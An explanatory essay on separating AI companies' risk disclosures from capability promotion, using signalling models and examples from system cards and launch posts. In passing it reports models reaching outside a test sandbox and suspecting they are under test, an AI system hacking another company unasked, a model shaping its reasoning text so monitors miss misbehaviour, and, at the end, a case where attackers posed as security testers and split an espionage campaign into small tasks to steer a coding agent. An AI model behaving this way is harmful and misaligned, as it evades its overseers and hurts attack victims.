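# How to tell AI risk disclosure from capability promotion

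## How a warning about AI can also promote it

Companies that build, sell or use artificial intelligence (AI) publish a lot about its dangers. Some are frontier developers, the few firms that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (maker of Claude). Many more are listed companies that use AI, or say they do, and have to tell shareholders what could go wrong with it. Both groups also have something to sell, such as a subscription, a share or a policy proposal, and when they describe the risk they often also describe how powerful the product is.

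A *risk disclosure* is a statement that gives an audience usable information about a harm, its likelihood or the limits of the safeguards against it. *Capability promotion* is a statement that raises an audience's estimate of what a company's AI can do, to the company's commercial or political benefit. Both definitions concern a statement's effect on its audience rather than the speaker's intention, and one sentence can have both effects.

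Some critics say that warnings about AI are marketing. The academic Gary Marcus said this in Daily Sabah in June 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic floated an industry-wide slowdown. Others, including the essayist Alexander (2026) in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reject that reading.

### Why danger and ability are often the same fact

Software security is the clearest example. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended, such as read private files. A defender who finds one writes a patch to fix it, while an attacker writes an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Before they find it, both do much the same work. They read the code, guess where it might fail, give it unusual inputs and watch what happens. An AI model that is good at this work can help either of them, so a test of its skill measures both the benefit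 and the danger.

Anthropic runs such a test on 1,829 publicly known vulnerabilities. Its Claude Mythos 5.2 model rediscovered 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, another of its models, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). That figure is a reason for a security team to buy Mythos. The same skill is why Anthropic offers Mythos mainly to organisations it has vetted. Everyone else gets Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with filters that block exploit writing and penetration testing (mock attacks on a computer system).

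In the June 2026 post that launched the earlier versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged that much advanced use of AI is "dual use", meaning that a request that helps a security professional or a biologist could be dangerous from somebody else. As a biological example, Anthropic had its models predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies. The test used unpublished candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics. The Mythos-class models beat sophisticated models built for protein work, despite having no explicit training for the task. Anthropic said the result was promising for gene therapy but also pointed to a risk, because the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. A caption adds that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, a limit that matters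 far more to a biosecurity specialist than to a buyer.

The overlap between warning and promotion is strongest when the harm comes from what a model can do on a bad actor's instructions, and much weaker when the model misbehaves unasked or a safeguard fails. The June post reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had made progress towards a "universal" jailbreak, a general method of getting round the filters, within a brief testing window, which is hard to read as a sales claim. Help Net Security described tests in which Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) across more than 1,800 scenarios. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. One could read the higher figure as a sign of resourcefulness, but it mostly describes a tool that does not stay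 where its owner puts it. Anthropic also reported that the newer models expressed suspicion of being under test more often than any other recent Claude model, which makes their behaviour outside the laboratory harder to predict and the 3.1% somewhat less reassuring.

### One sentence and four readers

Suppose a company truthfully announces, "Our new model finds serious flaws in widely used software so reliably that we are offering it only to vetted security teams." This example is invented, but it is close to real announcements.

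A customer who learns that the company is good at building models that read code will probably guess that the products she can buy are good too. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, gives the extreme version of this guess, that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails. But skill at finding software flaws is weak evidence that a model can draft a contract or answer a complaint well.

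To an investor, the sentence suggests that the company is ahead of its rivals and perhaps has more demand than it is willing to meet. It also contains bad news, since the company has shut out part of its market and may face lawsuits or new rules if the vetting fails. The investor learns nothing about revenue or how long the lead will last.

A regulator learns that the company considers the ability dangerous enough to restrict, which is worth having on record. The regulator still doesn't know what test led to that judgement, what result would have changed it, or who does the vetting.

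The security engineer gets the most practical message, which is that flaws will need repair sooner because other people, some with worse intentions, will soon have similar tools. After the June launch, the security advisory firm IANS published *Anthropic Releases ‘Fable 5’ as Guardrailed Version of Mythos* (2026), in which its experts recommended assuming that attackers and defenders already use AI to find flaws, keeping a better inventory of one's own systems, and cutting patch deadlines to hours or days. The engineer would still like to know which programs the company tested, how serious the flaws were, and whether the model writes working exploits or only identifies suspicious code.

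The sentence therefore conveys almost all of its promotional message, but it mainly gives the two readers who have a duty to protect somebody a reason to ask for more information. The company could shift the balance by adding, "It wrote working exploits for 40 of the 200 flaws it found, and our filter missed three in every hundred disguised requests." The exploit figure informs the engineer but also advertises the model, while the filter's miss rate is almost entirely risk disclosure.

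Even restricting access to an AI system can help sell it. The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* cites studies going back to the 1940s in which speakers who acknowledged the weaknesses of an argument made it more persuasive, especially to educated or sceptical audiences. By that reasoning, a company that says "we are offering it only to vetted teams" makes its claim that the system "finds serious flaws" easier to believe. The statement would have the same effect if the company were simply being candid.

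### AI washing and safetywashing

Two other terms for misleading statements are based on greenwashing, the practice of making a company or product seem less harmful to the environment than it is.

*AI washing* means exaggerating or inventing a company's use of, investment in or ability with AI. The law firm Winston & Strawn defines it similarly, as false, misleading or exaggerated claims about the AI capabilities of a firm's products and services. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) uses the term for false statements about the use of AI. It announced its first settled cases, against two investment advisers, in March 2024 (Morgan Lewis, 2024). In *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, Elsayed (2026) sorts the practice into types. A firm may relabel a fixed set of rules as "AI-powered", or advertise a service as fully autonomous when people do part of the work. It may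 use words like "intelligent" with no technical detail, or add a basic model that changes nothing. It may also keep quiet about known failures, or publish an ethics pledge with no policy, board or audit behind it. Elsayed argues that all this is possible because outsiders struggle to verify technical claims.

The empty ethics pledge comes close to *safetywashing*, which means presenting work or results as safety progress when they do little to make systems safer. Adam Scholl proposed the word in his 2022 essay *Safetywashing*, though a reader replied that people in AI ethics were already using it in 2018. Scholl compared safetywashing to Chevron's two-acre butterfly preserve. He said the oil company spends little on the butterflies and many millions on advertisements about them. The 2023 post *Beware safety-washing* applies the word more broadly, to companies that mislead people into thinking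 that a product is safe or that safety is a high priority for the firm.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made this idea measurable in *Safetywashing*. They ran 26 chat models through 12 standard tests of ability and combined the results into a single capability score. The score weights the tests to capture the largest differences between models (the first principal component), and it accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the same models on benchmarks that developers present as tests of safety or alignment, and checked how closely those rankings matched the capability ranking. For MT-Bench, which uses 80 multi-part questions to measure how far people would prefer a model's answers, the correlation with capability was 78.7%. The mathematics sections of the two main US college entrance exams, which are meant to measure much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%. A developer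 could therefore train a larger model, get a higher MT-Bench score and announce progress on alignment without doing any separate safety work. The exact figures come from models that are now old, but the mechanism does not depend on them.

On MT-Bench, a gain in ability is mistaken for a gain in safety, whereas in the software example it also increases the danger. Ren and colleagues explain that both happen because a more capable system causes fewer accidents but does more damage when someone misuses it.

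A true warning about a powerful model is neither kind of washing, even if it helps sell the model. A company that warns of an ability its model lacks is AI washing, even though it presents that ability as a danger.

### The documents in which companies speak of AI risk

The same fact about a model can turn up in several kinds of document, written for different people.

| Document | Main audience | Purpose |
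|---|---|---|
| Launch post | Customers, software developers, the press | To announce a model and sell it |
| System card | Researchers, outside testers, officials, large customers | To describe a model's tests, abilities, risks and safeguards, usually at release |
| Incident report | People affected, authorities, other developers | To account for something that went wrong |
| Executive essay | Officials, journalists, staff, the public | To argue for a policy or a view of the future |
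| Annual report | Shareholders and the market regulator | To report on the business, including what could harm the investment |
| Prospectus | People deciding whether to buy newly offered securities | To sell the securities and set out their risks |

Launch posts mix the two kinds of statement most freely. Near the top of its June post, Anthropic ranked Fable 5 above every model it had ever made generally available. In the next paragraph it warned that without safeguards, misuse in areas like cybersecurity could cause serious damage, and in the one after that it credited Mythos 5 with "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world". It gave the price two paragraphs later, and further down, the payments company Stripe reported that the model had compressed months of engineering into days. The warning also serves an ordinary commercial purpose here, since customers need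 to know why a weaker model will answer some of their requests (in fewer than 5% of sessions, by Anthropic's figures). The contents list of the November successor, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), puts performance, coding, cybersecurity and science before safety.

System cards are more technical, but they open in a similar way. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 begins with advances in coding and problem-solving, followed immediately by the safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Quanta Magazine (2026) compares these cards to product labels and objects that they look like compulsory consumer warnings even though companies volunteer them. Publication was voluntary when OpenAI released the GPT-4 card in 2023, but California has since made some of this reporting compulsory for frontier developers.

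An incident report that admits a failure can also reveal what an AI system is able to do. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI system had hacked into another AI company on its own. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) quotes a description of the hack as an "unprecedented cyber incident". Readers learned both that OpenAI had failed to contain the system and that the system could carry out a real intrusion. Threat reports are similar but cover misuse by people. Anderson Morris's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development* mentions one from September 2026, in which Anthropic described how various actors had used Claude for weapons development, surveillance and fraud.

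Executives have the most freedom in their essays, which don't have to follow a test format or filing rule. In "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. In the same essay, he offered to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Three months earlier, in "Policy on the AI Exponential", he had argued that political institutions move too slowly for AI. As evidence, he wrote that in four years models had gone from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A legislator may take that as a reason to act quickly, and a software buyer may take it as a recommendation. Quartz wrote that another of his essays reads as both a threat assessment and a "positioning statement".

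Securities law governs the contents of annual reports and prospectuses, and a company can face legal claims over what it misstates or leaves out. Listed companies have been writing about AI in their annual reports for years, but the frontier developers OpenAI and Anthropic announced only in June 2026 that they had filed preliminary papers for a sale of shares, the step that leads to a prospectus.

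### True, useful, and why somebody said it

People arguing about these documents tend to mix up three questions: whether a statement is true, whether it is useful, and why the company made it. Answering one does not settle the others.

Checking whether a statement is true means comparing it with the facts, including any it omits. Quanta Magazine gives the example of a much-repeated story about GPT-4's behaviour in testing, which OpenAI told in the model's system card. The story is not made up, but OpenAI left out the prompts and interventions of the humans involved. A reader who does not know about them will overestimate what the model did by itself.

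A statement is useful if a particular reader could act differently after reading it. An engineer can plan around the number of disguised requests that get past a filter, but she can't act on the statement that "AI may pose serious risks to society," even though it is true.

Motive is the hardest of the three to establish, because outsiders cannot observe it and several people with different aims usually write a company's documents. It is also often mixed. Scholl's other example is hotels that use signs to ask guests to reuse their towels. He guesses that such signs do slightly more good than harm to the environment and that some of the people who put them up earnestly care, but he suspects that hotels would care less about wasted water if their utilities were cheaper.

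Most of the bad inferences come from judging whether a claim is true by the speaker's motive. A company's profiting from a claim is a good reason to check it, but poor evidence that it is false. Sincerity is also poor evidence that a claim is true. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was no marketing stunt. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* grants that many of them believe it but calls their percentages guesswork. Serazio grants that the risks can be real but still counts the warnings as part of the sale, "intentional or not". A person could hold all three positions, because Coxon is talking about belief, Big Technology about evidence and Serazio about effect.

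How much a company's motive for issuing a warning matters depends on the decision being made. An engineer deciding whether to patch a server tonight only needs to know whether the claim is true and whether it covers her software. A legislator who has to rely on the same company's promises for the next five years also needs to consider why the company made the claim.

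## What makes a statement informative: cheap talk, costly signals and checkable claims

Outsiders cannot see a company's motive, so they have to infer why it issued a warning from what it said and did. Economists have modelled this kind of inference since the 1970s, usually using job applicants and salesmen as examples. In their models, an audience can believe a speaker who has a stake in the outcome if the two want the same thing, if the audience can check the claim, or if the speaker has done something that would not be worthwhile for a liar.

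### How far evidence should move a belief

A *signal* is an observable feature of a statement or action that is more common when one explanation of it is true than when another is. Suppose that there are only two kinds of firm. A sincere firm warns because it expects the harm, and a promotional firm warns because of what the warning does for its business. Real firms mix the two motives, but the simplification makes the arithmetic easy. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then takes this form:

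odds of sincerity after the evidence = odds before × (chance that a sincere firm produces the evidence ÷ chance that a promotional firm does)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) used it to define good, bad and neutral news. Evidence is neutral when it is equally likely whatever the truth is, so it should not change anyone's beliefs.

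The figures below are illustrative. An observer starts out thinking a firm is 50% likely to be sincere, which is odds of one to one.

| What the firm does | Sincere firms that do it | Promotional firms that do it | Likelihood ratio | Belief in sincerity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues a warning | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 53% |
| Issues no warning | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 33% |
| Delays a product at its own expense | 40% | 5% | 8 | 89% |
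| Does not delay | 60% | 95% | 0.63 | 39% |

A warning is weak evidence that a firm is sincere, because nearly every sincere firm warns but most promotional firms do too. A delay is strong evidence of sincerity, but fewer than half of sincere firms choose one, so an observer should not hold the lack of a delay too strongly against a firm.

The result is sensitive to the small number in the third row. If 20% of promotional firms would have delayed anyway, perhaps because the product was not ready, the ratio drops from 8 to 2 and the belief ends at 67%. Even with the original ratio of 8, a sceptic who began at 10% would reach only 47%. Repeated warnings add almost nothing after the first, because a firm that has issued one will probably issue more whatever its motive. Multiplying the ratios for five warnings would therefore overstate the evidence, raising an observer's belief from 50% to 64%.

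### Cheap talk

*Cheap talk* is a statement that the speaker gives up nothing by making and that no one can check or penalise. It can still carry information. For example, a taxi driver believes the address a passenger gives because both of them want to get to the right house.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyzed communication between two parties whose interests only partly match. A sender knows a fact that the receiver does not, and the receiver takes an action that affects them both. They showed that the sender's message is always coarse, in that he divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which one contains the truth. They also showed that, under some further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two parties' preferences become more alike.

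Suppose, for example, that a model's danger lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A regulator wants to act on the true value. The company wants the regulator to act as if the danger were 0.1 higher, perhaps because a dangerous model also looks capable. It doesn't want to exaggerate further, because a badly frightened regulator might ban the model. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the regulator's action and the action that side wanted.

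If the regulator took exact figures at face value, the company would add 0.1 to each of them. The regulator would learn to subtract 0.1, the company would add more, and exact figures would become useless. The company can still communicate with two vague messages, "low" for danger below 0.3 and "high" for danger above it. The regulator responds to "low" as though the danger were 0.15 and to "high" as though it were 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A company whose model sits exactly at 0.3 would like a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it doesn't mind which word it uses. Below 0.3, the response to "low" is closer to what the company wants, so honesty is in its own interest.

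In general the boundary falls at ½ − 2*b*, where *b* is the amount by which the company wants to exaggerate. Once *b* reaches ¼, no boundary is possible, and the regulator should ignore whatever the company says. The regulator should also ignore the statements of a company that always wants to look as powerful as possible. *An experimental study of strategic information transmission* tested the theory in the laboratory and found that, as predicted, messages became less informative as the players' preferences moved apart.

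How informative an unsupported warning is therefore depends on its audience. A company that has found a flaw in widely used software generally wants engineers to patch it, so engineers have reason to believe the warning even without evidence. Investors have much less reason to believe it, because the company wants to impress them. This also partly explains why corporate warnings are vague. When an audience suspects a company of exaggerating, the company may not be able to credibly convey anything more specific than "serious risks", even if it knows precisely what the risks are.

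### Claims an audience can check

Claims can be precise again when somebody can verify them afterwards. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a doctor. Patients can check which medical school he attended and how many malpractice suits he faces, but not the claim "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", mainly because nobody has defined "best". In much the same way, outsiders can check an AI developer's claim that "our filter missed three in every hundred requests on this published test", but not "our safest model yet".

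Checkable facts also make silence informative. Grossman imagines a seller of boxed apples who may say as little as he likes but may not lie. Buyers can see that a box holds up to 100. If the seller says "at least six", they should conclude it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should assume the box is empty. The seller foresees this and states the true number. Grossman shows that the argument works even for a monopolist who will never meet his customers again.

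With several sellers, silence unravels in steps. Suppose four companies know that their filters miss 2, 5, 9 and 16 of every hundred harmful requests. If none of them publishes its rate, customers assume the average, 8, so the companies that miss 2 and 5 gain by publishing. Customers then assume the average of the remaining two, 12.5, so the company that misses 9 publishes as well, and customers can infer that the last company is the worst. By this reasoning, a developer that reports a model's coding scores in detail but omits its safety test results deserves to be rated low on safety.

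The argument needs the ban on lying, which in practice means legal penalties for false statements, but the ban is not enough on its own. Milgrom proved a similar result for a salesman who can conceal facts but not misstate them, and acknowledged that it rests on the demanding assumption that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". Someone who cannot tell whether a developer ran a test also cannot tell whether the developer is withholding a bad result or has no result to report.

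In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only *k* of the salesman's *N* facts, and the salesman reports the *k* most favourable. If a company publishes its best five results out of twelve and the weakest of the five is 80%, a careful reader can infer that the other seven are no better than 80%, but not whether they are 79% or 10%.

Real audiences are often less careful than that. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple game in which senders could disclose or withhold what they knew. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average, so they had good reason to withhold bad news.

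Readers may also disagree about which facts are bad. In *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Philip Bond and Yao Zeng argue that a firm that dislikes risk may prefer to say nothing when it does not know whether its reader wants a high number or a low one. In their model, firms with extreme values stay silent and firms in the middle disclose. They point to evidence that top business schools are the least likely to publish their rankings. An AI model's hacking score is this kind of number, since a high one pleases a customer for security software and alarms a regulator. If Bond and Zeng are right, silence about the score suggests that it is extreme, but not whether it is high or low.

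Some facts can also be checked in principle but not in practice. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research organisation Simula, reports that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the system card's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks or on very large computing budgets. Simula adds that such practices are common across the industry. A developer may also have a good reason to withhold information, since publishing the details of a working exploit would help attackers. An observer who expects sincere and promotional firms to withhold those details equally often should not treat the withholding as evidence of either motive.

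Grossman proposes that when quality is too hard to verify, a seller can instead offer a guarantee against some event that everyone can see. A buyer cannot easily judge how well a manufacturer built a car, but she can tell when it breaks down. A full warranty is expensive for a seller whose cars break down often, so she should be wary if he offers less than one. An AI company likewise cannot prove that its safeguards are sound, but it could agree to pay when a particular kind of failure occurs.

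### When an action separates the sincere from the rest

The idea that a promise can be informative because it is harder for some people to make than for others goes back to *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). In Spence's model, an employer cannot observe how productive an applicant is before hiring. Productive and unproductive applicants alike will call themselves excellent, so the employer looks at education instead.

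In Spence's example, Group I workers are worth 1 to the employer and Group II workers are worth 2. An amount *y* of education costs a Group I worker *y*, in effort as well as money, and a Group II worker half as much. The education doesn't change anyone's productivity. The employer decides to pay 2 to everybody with at least *y\** of it and 1 to everybody else, so qualifying is worth 1 extra. Group II workers will qualify if *y\**/2 is less than 1, and Group I workers won't if *y\** is more than 1. Both conditions hold when *y\** is between 1 and 2, and the employer can then tell each worker's productivity from the diploma.

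The condition carries over directly to companies. If *B* is the benefit of being believed, an action separates sincere firms from insincere ones when

cost to a sincere firm < *B* < cost to an insincere firm

A *costly signal* is an action that is informative because a speaker who did not mean it would find it too expensive. The cost must be lower for sincere firms than for insincere ones, because if it were the same, either both would take the action or neither would. Spence counts psychological costs along with financial ones, and by that measure a delay costs a sincere firm less. Both kinds of firm lose sales, but one that fears an accident also benefits from postponing the risk.

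Using a single *B* assumes, perhaps wrongly, that both kinds of firm gain equally from being believed. Suppose that a delay costs a sincere firm $40 million and an insincere one $90 million. If being believed is worth $60 million to each, only the sincere firm delays. But if the insincere firm could exploit the public's trust for $100 million, it will delay too, and the delay will no longer show which firm is sincere. Patell and Guest (2026) find the same problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which studies how the United States might reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive state gains more from calming its rivals than a peaceful one does, so it will pay any fixed cost that a peaceful state would.

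Spence's job market differs from the AI industry in two respects, one of which makes a developer's statements more credible and the other harder to check. His applicants appear once and have no reputation to protect, whereas a frontier developer talks to the same officials and customers every few months and can lose their trust, so even its cheap talk has some credibility. But Spence's employer learns how productive each worker is some time after hiring, and can then correct any mistaken belief about diplomas. A legislator may wait years to learn whether a company's caution was real, and may never find out if no accident happens.

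### Four ways to pay

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts costly signals in AI into four types. The scheme comes from the political scientist Kai Quek, who derived it in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) by asking when the signaller incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the signaller does later.

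| Type | When the signaller pays | Does the cost depend on keeping its word? | CSET's examples in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Large investments in testing facilities; licensing and registration requirements |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Sustained verification of AI systems; accounting tools for the chips in data centres |
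| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it recovers some of the cost if it keeps its word | Investment in more interpretable models |

CSET defines a costly signal as one for which the sender loses something if it backs down. That definition fits tied hands better than sunk costs, because sunk money is gone whatever the company does next. Reducible costs are the least familiar type. Quek gives the example of someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed. Packing took effort, but it makes leaving easier. Similarly, a developer that promises to explain its models' decisions can keep that promise more cheaply if it has already paid for research into how the models work.

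Quek ran four experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017 to see which costs people find convincing. Participants read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory, and that the threat had a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely X was to carry it out. With sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs, only a cost of 10 made the threat more credible than a cost of 0. With reducible costs, credibility rose from 0 to 2 and again from 2 to 10. The results suggest that audiences may disregard small costs. However, threats between invented countries are very different from product announcements, and the ratings measure what persuades people, which need not be what separates honest speakers from bluffers.

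Tied hands are the easiest type of costly signal for a company to offer, since a pledge requires nothing up front. A pledge restrains the company only to the extent that somebody will punish a breach, and the company may be able to rewrite it. In 2026 Anthropic loosened its safety pledge, and according to The Next Web the new version commits it only to matching competitors' safety efforts. Patell and Guest call a related problem "type shift". Standard signalling models assume that the signaller's intentions stay fixed, but leaders leave and people change their minds, especially once they gain power. Even a sincere pledge can therefore be a poor guide to what a company will do in three years. Patell and Guest consider reducible costs more promising, and suggest that a state could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its commitment. A company could do the same with a deposit,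 although the sum would have to exceed what it stood to gain from breaking its word.

### When the warning pays, or shows the wrong thing

All these models treat the signal as a burden on the sender, but a warning about AI may benefit the company that issues it. Spence notes that education can bring returns besides a better wage, such as status, and says that these should be counted as benefits. Suppose that a warning about a model's hacking ability loses a company $5 million from nervous customers and brings in $20 million from security teams, for a net gain of $15 million. A promotional firm would issue that warning even if nobody took it as a sign of sincerity, so the separating condition cannot hold. If promotional firms warned more often than sincere ones, the likelihood ratio would fall below 1, and the warning would count slightly against the speaker's sincerity, though it could still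 be true.

A warning about a failing safeguard has little promotional value, so it is more likely to carry a real cost. Companies may also misjudge the cost or not think of themselves as signalling. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that not all signals are intentional and that commercial actors may see costs differently from governments.

An action may also be informative about the wrong trait, a problem Spence touches on in a footnote. A signal can be easier to send for people with one kind of ability but no easier for people with another. *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, recounts that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public, and gave access to selected partners instead. Because only a company with a formidable model has one worth holding back, the decision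 is evidence of ability, whether or not it is also evidence of caution.

When a company withholds a model, that can be much better evidence that the model is strong than that the company is cautious. In an invented example, half of all companies have a very strong model and half don't. Half of each group is cautious, and the other half is merely promotional. Among companies with a very strong model, 40% of the cautious ones and 30% of the promotional ones would withhold it, compared with 2% of companies without one. An observer who sees a company withhold its model should raise her belief that the model is very strong from 50% to 95%, but her belief that the company is cautious only from 50% to 57%.

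The 2% figure depends on weak companies being unable to fake it, because outside partners get to use the model and would notice. If companies could instead announce a model that nobody else had seen, and 30% of weak companies did so, an announcement would raise the estimated probability that a company is strong to only 54%.

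## Signals in the wording of a risk statement

Most people who read a warning about AI can judge it only by its text. Text is easy to write, but a promotional firm will avoid some kinds of sentence, either because somebody could catch a lie or because the truth would spoil the advertisement. The eight features below are signals for that reason. A company can fake every one of them, and an honest company can have a good reason to omit any of them.

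### Events, numbers and denominators

*Specific events and numbers* are a signal of disclosure because inventing them is risky. Any company that sells a capable model can write that "AI could enable cyberattacks", but if it writes that an intruder used its model against about 30 organisations in September, a victim or the police may be able to contradict it.

Vague wording is common. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models that anyone can run. About three-quarters of the model cards (the descriptions published with each model) had fields on safety, but these often held only a disclaimer such as "may generate harmful content" and didn't explain how the developer tested the model or how it failed. Researchers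 have also found a lot of boilerplate in annual reports.

A company can make a risk statement look specific by including exact figures unrelated to the harm, such as the number of hours its testers worked. Vagueness can also be innocent, since the wording may come from a vague template. Chae and colleagues found that model cards from the same developer resembled each other, and that a model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how much its card covered such topics.

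Readers need *denominators, error rates and baselines* to judge a number. Suppose a company announces that its model found 200 serious flaws in popular software. If the model raised 1,000 alarms, four out of five were false. If a free scanner already finds 150 of the 200, the model added 50. Both facts make the announcement less impressive, but an engineer needs them to estimate how much time the model will save or waste her team. A promotional firm would rather omit them, and critics have alleged that Anthropic left error rates out of its claims about Claude Mythos Preview.

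The usual way to fake this signal is to pick a weak baseline, such as an old model. Sometimes, though, nobody knows the denominator, as when a company has caught ten groups misusing its model but can't say how many it missed.

Missing details are also so common that they are weak evidence against any one company. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered more than 100,000 published test results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric, they could not find one or more of the basic settings, such as the prompt template, that another laboratory would need to repeat the test. If nearly every developer omits something, whether sincere or not, the likelihood ratio for an omission is close to 1. A complete set of details is much rarer, so it is stronger evidence about the company that publishes it.

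### Unflattering results and stated limits

A result that embarrasses the company is one of the better signals of disclosure, but dangerous results aren't always embarrassing. A purely promotional firm might readily admit that its model can write exploits, but it would leave out how often its filter fails.

Companies can fake candour by confessing to something small, or to a fault in a model that nobody can buy. They can also present a strength as a confession, for example by regretting that a model is too capable for the existing tests. A company that reports no failure may be innocent, because it had none to report or no test that would have revealed one. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) gives an example of a missing test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which matters because developers read that reasoning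 to catch misbehaviour. Nobody knew this when the model was released, because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist.

*Stated limits of the tests* narrow a claim, whether it is alarming or reassuring. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on the reporting of AI evaluations and concludes that developers should state, among other things, which languages they tested, which prompts they used and how they scored the answers. A score can convey little without such details. The paper's own summary card for the model OLMo 2 lists a safety result of 80.6, with "N.A" in the column for the metric.

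A fake limit is one that would apply to any model. When Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, its model card listed the general limitations of frontier models, such as hallucinations, plus occasional slowdowns and timeouts, according to thezvi's long newsletter review, *Gemini 4 Argon*. But the card was only 14 pages long, and Google published a 217-page safety report beside it. A reader should look for a longer document before counting a missing limit against a developer.

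### What happened and who did it

A promotional firm can safely say that harm *may* happen because that statement can stay unfalsified for decades, unlike a statement that harm *has* happened, which can be false today. Wording about the future can also hide a past event, as when a company warns that an intruder might steal data after one already has. US securities law addresses this practice. A company can also describe a staged test as though it had happened in the real world.

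The innocent explanation is stronger for "may" than for any other signal, because the worst harms from AI have not happened yet and a useful warning has to come first. Readers can still ask how the company arrived at the word. Google wrote that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" several thresholds for dangerous ability, including one for help with cyberattacks and one for biological information. The model may or may not be near those thresholds, and Google is describing it without its safeguards. These hedges may be accurate, but to act on them a reader needs to know what test result would have let Google rule the thresholds out.

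*A named actor* gives the reader somebody to question. "Safeguards were bypassed" leaves open whose safeguards they were and who bypassed them. A company that writes "our filter failed to recognise the request" admits a fault. A company can fake this signal by naming only outsiders, such as a "highly sophisticated" attacker, and leaving out its own decisions. It can also present the model as the actor, as if nobody had trained or released it. An author may have decent reasons for using the passive voice, though. The attacker may be unknown, a victim may want privacy, and scientists write "samples were tested" out of habit.

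### Details to check and remedies to buy

*Details that outsiders can check* have the force Grossman described for the doctor's medical school, but only if the right people can check them in time. In computer security, the standard form is the indicator of compromise (IoC), a trace of an attack that defenders can search for in their own records, such as an internet address or the fingerprint of a malicious file. Someone who made up an attack would have to make up the traces too, and nobody would find them.

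A company can appear to offer checkable details by giving ones that only its own staff can confirm, or by counting on nobody to check. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their collection. Companies can also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Publishing an attacker's addresses alerts the attacker, who can then change them, and police may ask a company to delay disclosure.

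Finally, *a remedy that is not the company's own product* suggests that the warning isn't a sales pitch. A company passes this test if it advises customers to install patches or switch off a feature, and does less well if it advises them to buy a subscription. It can fake the signal by adding general advice about cooperation, or by recommending rules that would hurt its rivals more than itself. The absence of this signal is probably weaker evidence of promotion than the absence of any of the other seven, because a company's product can be the right remedy, as vaccines are when their makers warn about influenza.

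### The espionage report of November 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a hacking campaign by a group that the company said was sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They chose the targets and built a framework that broke each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the hackers told Claude that they were doing defensive tests for a security firm. Claude mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. The hackers approved the move to each critical stage. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, and believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack without substantial human intervention.

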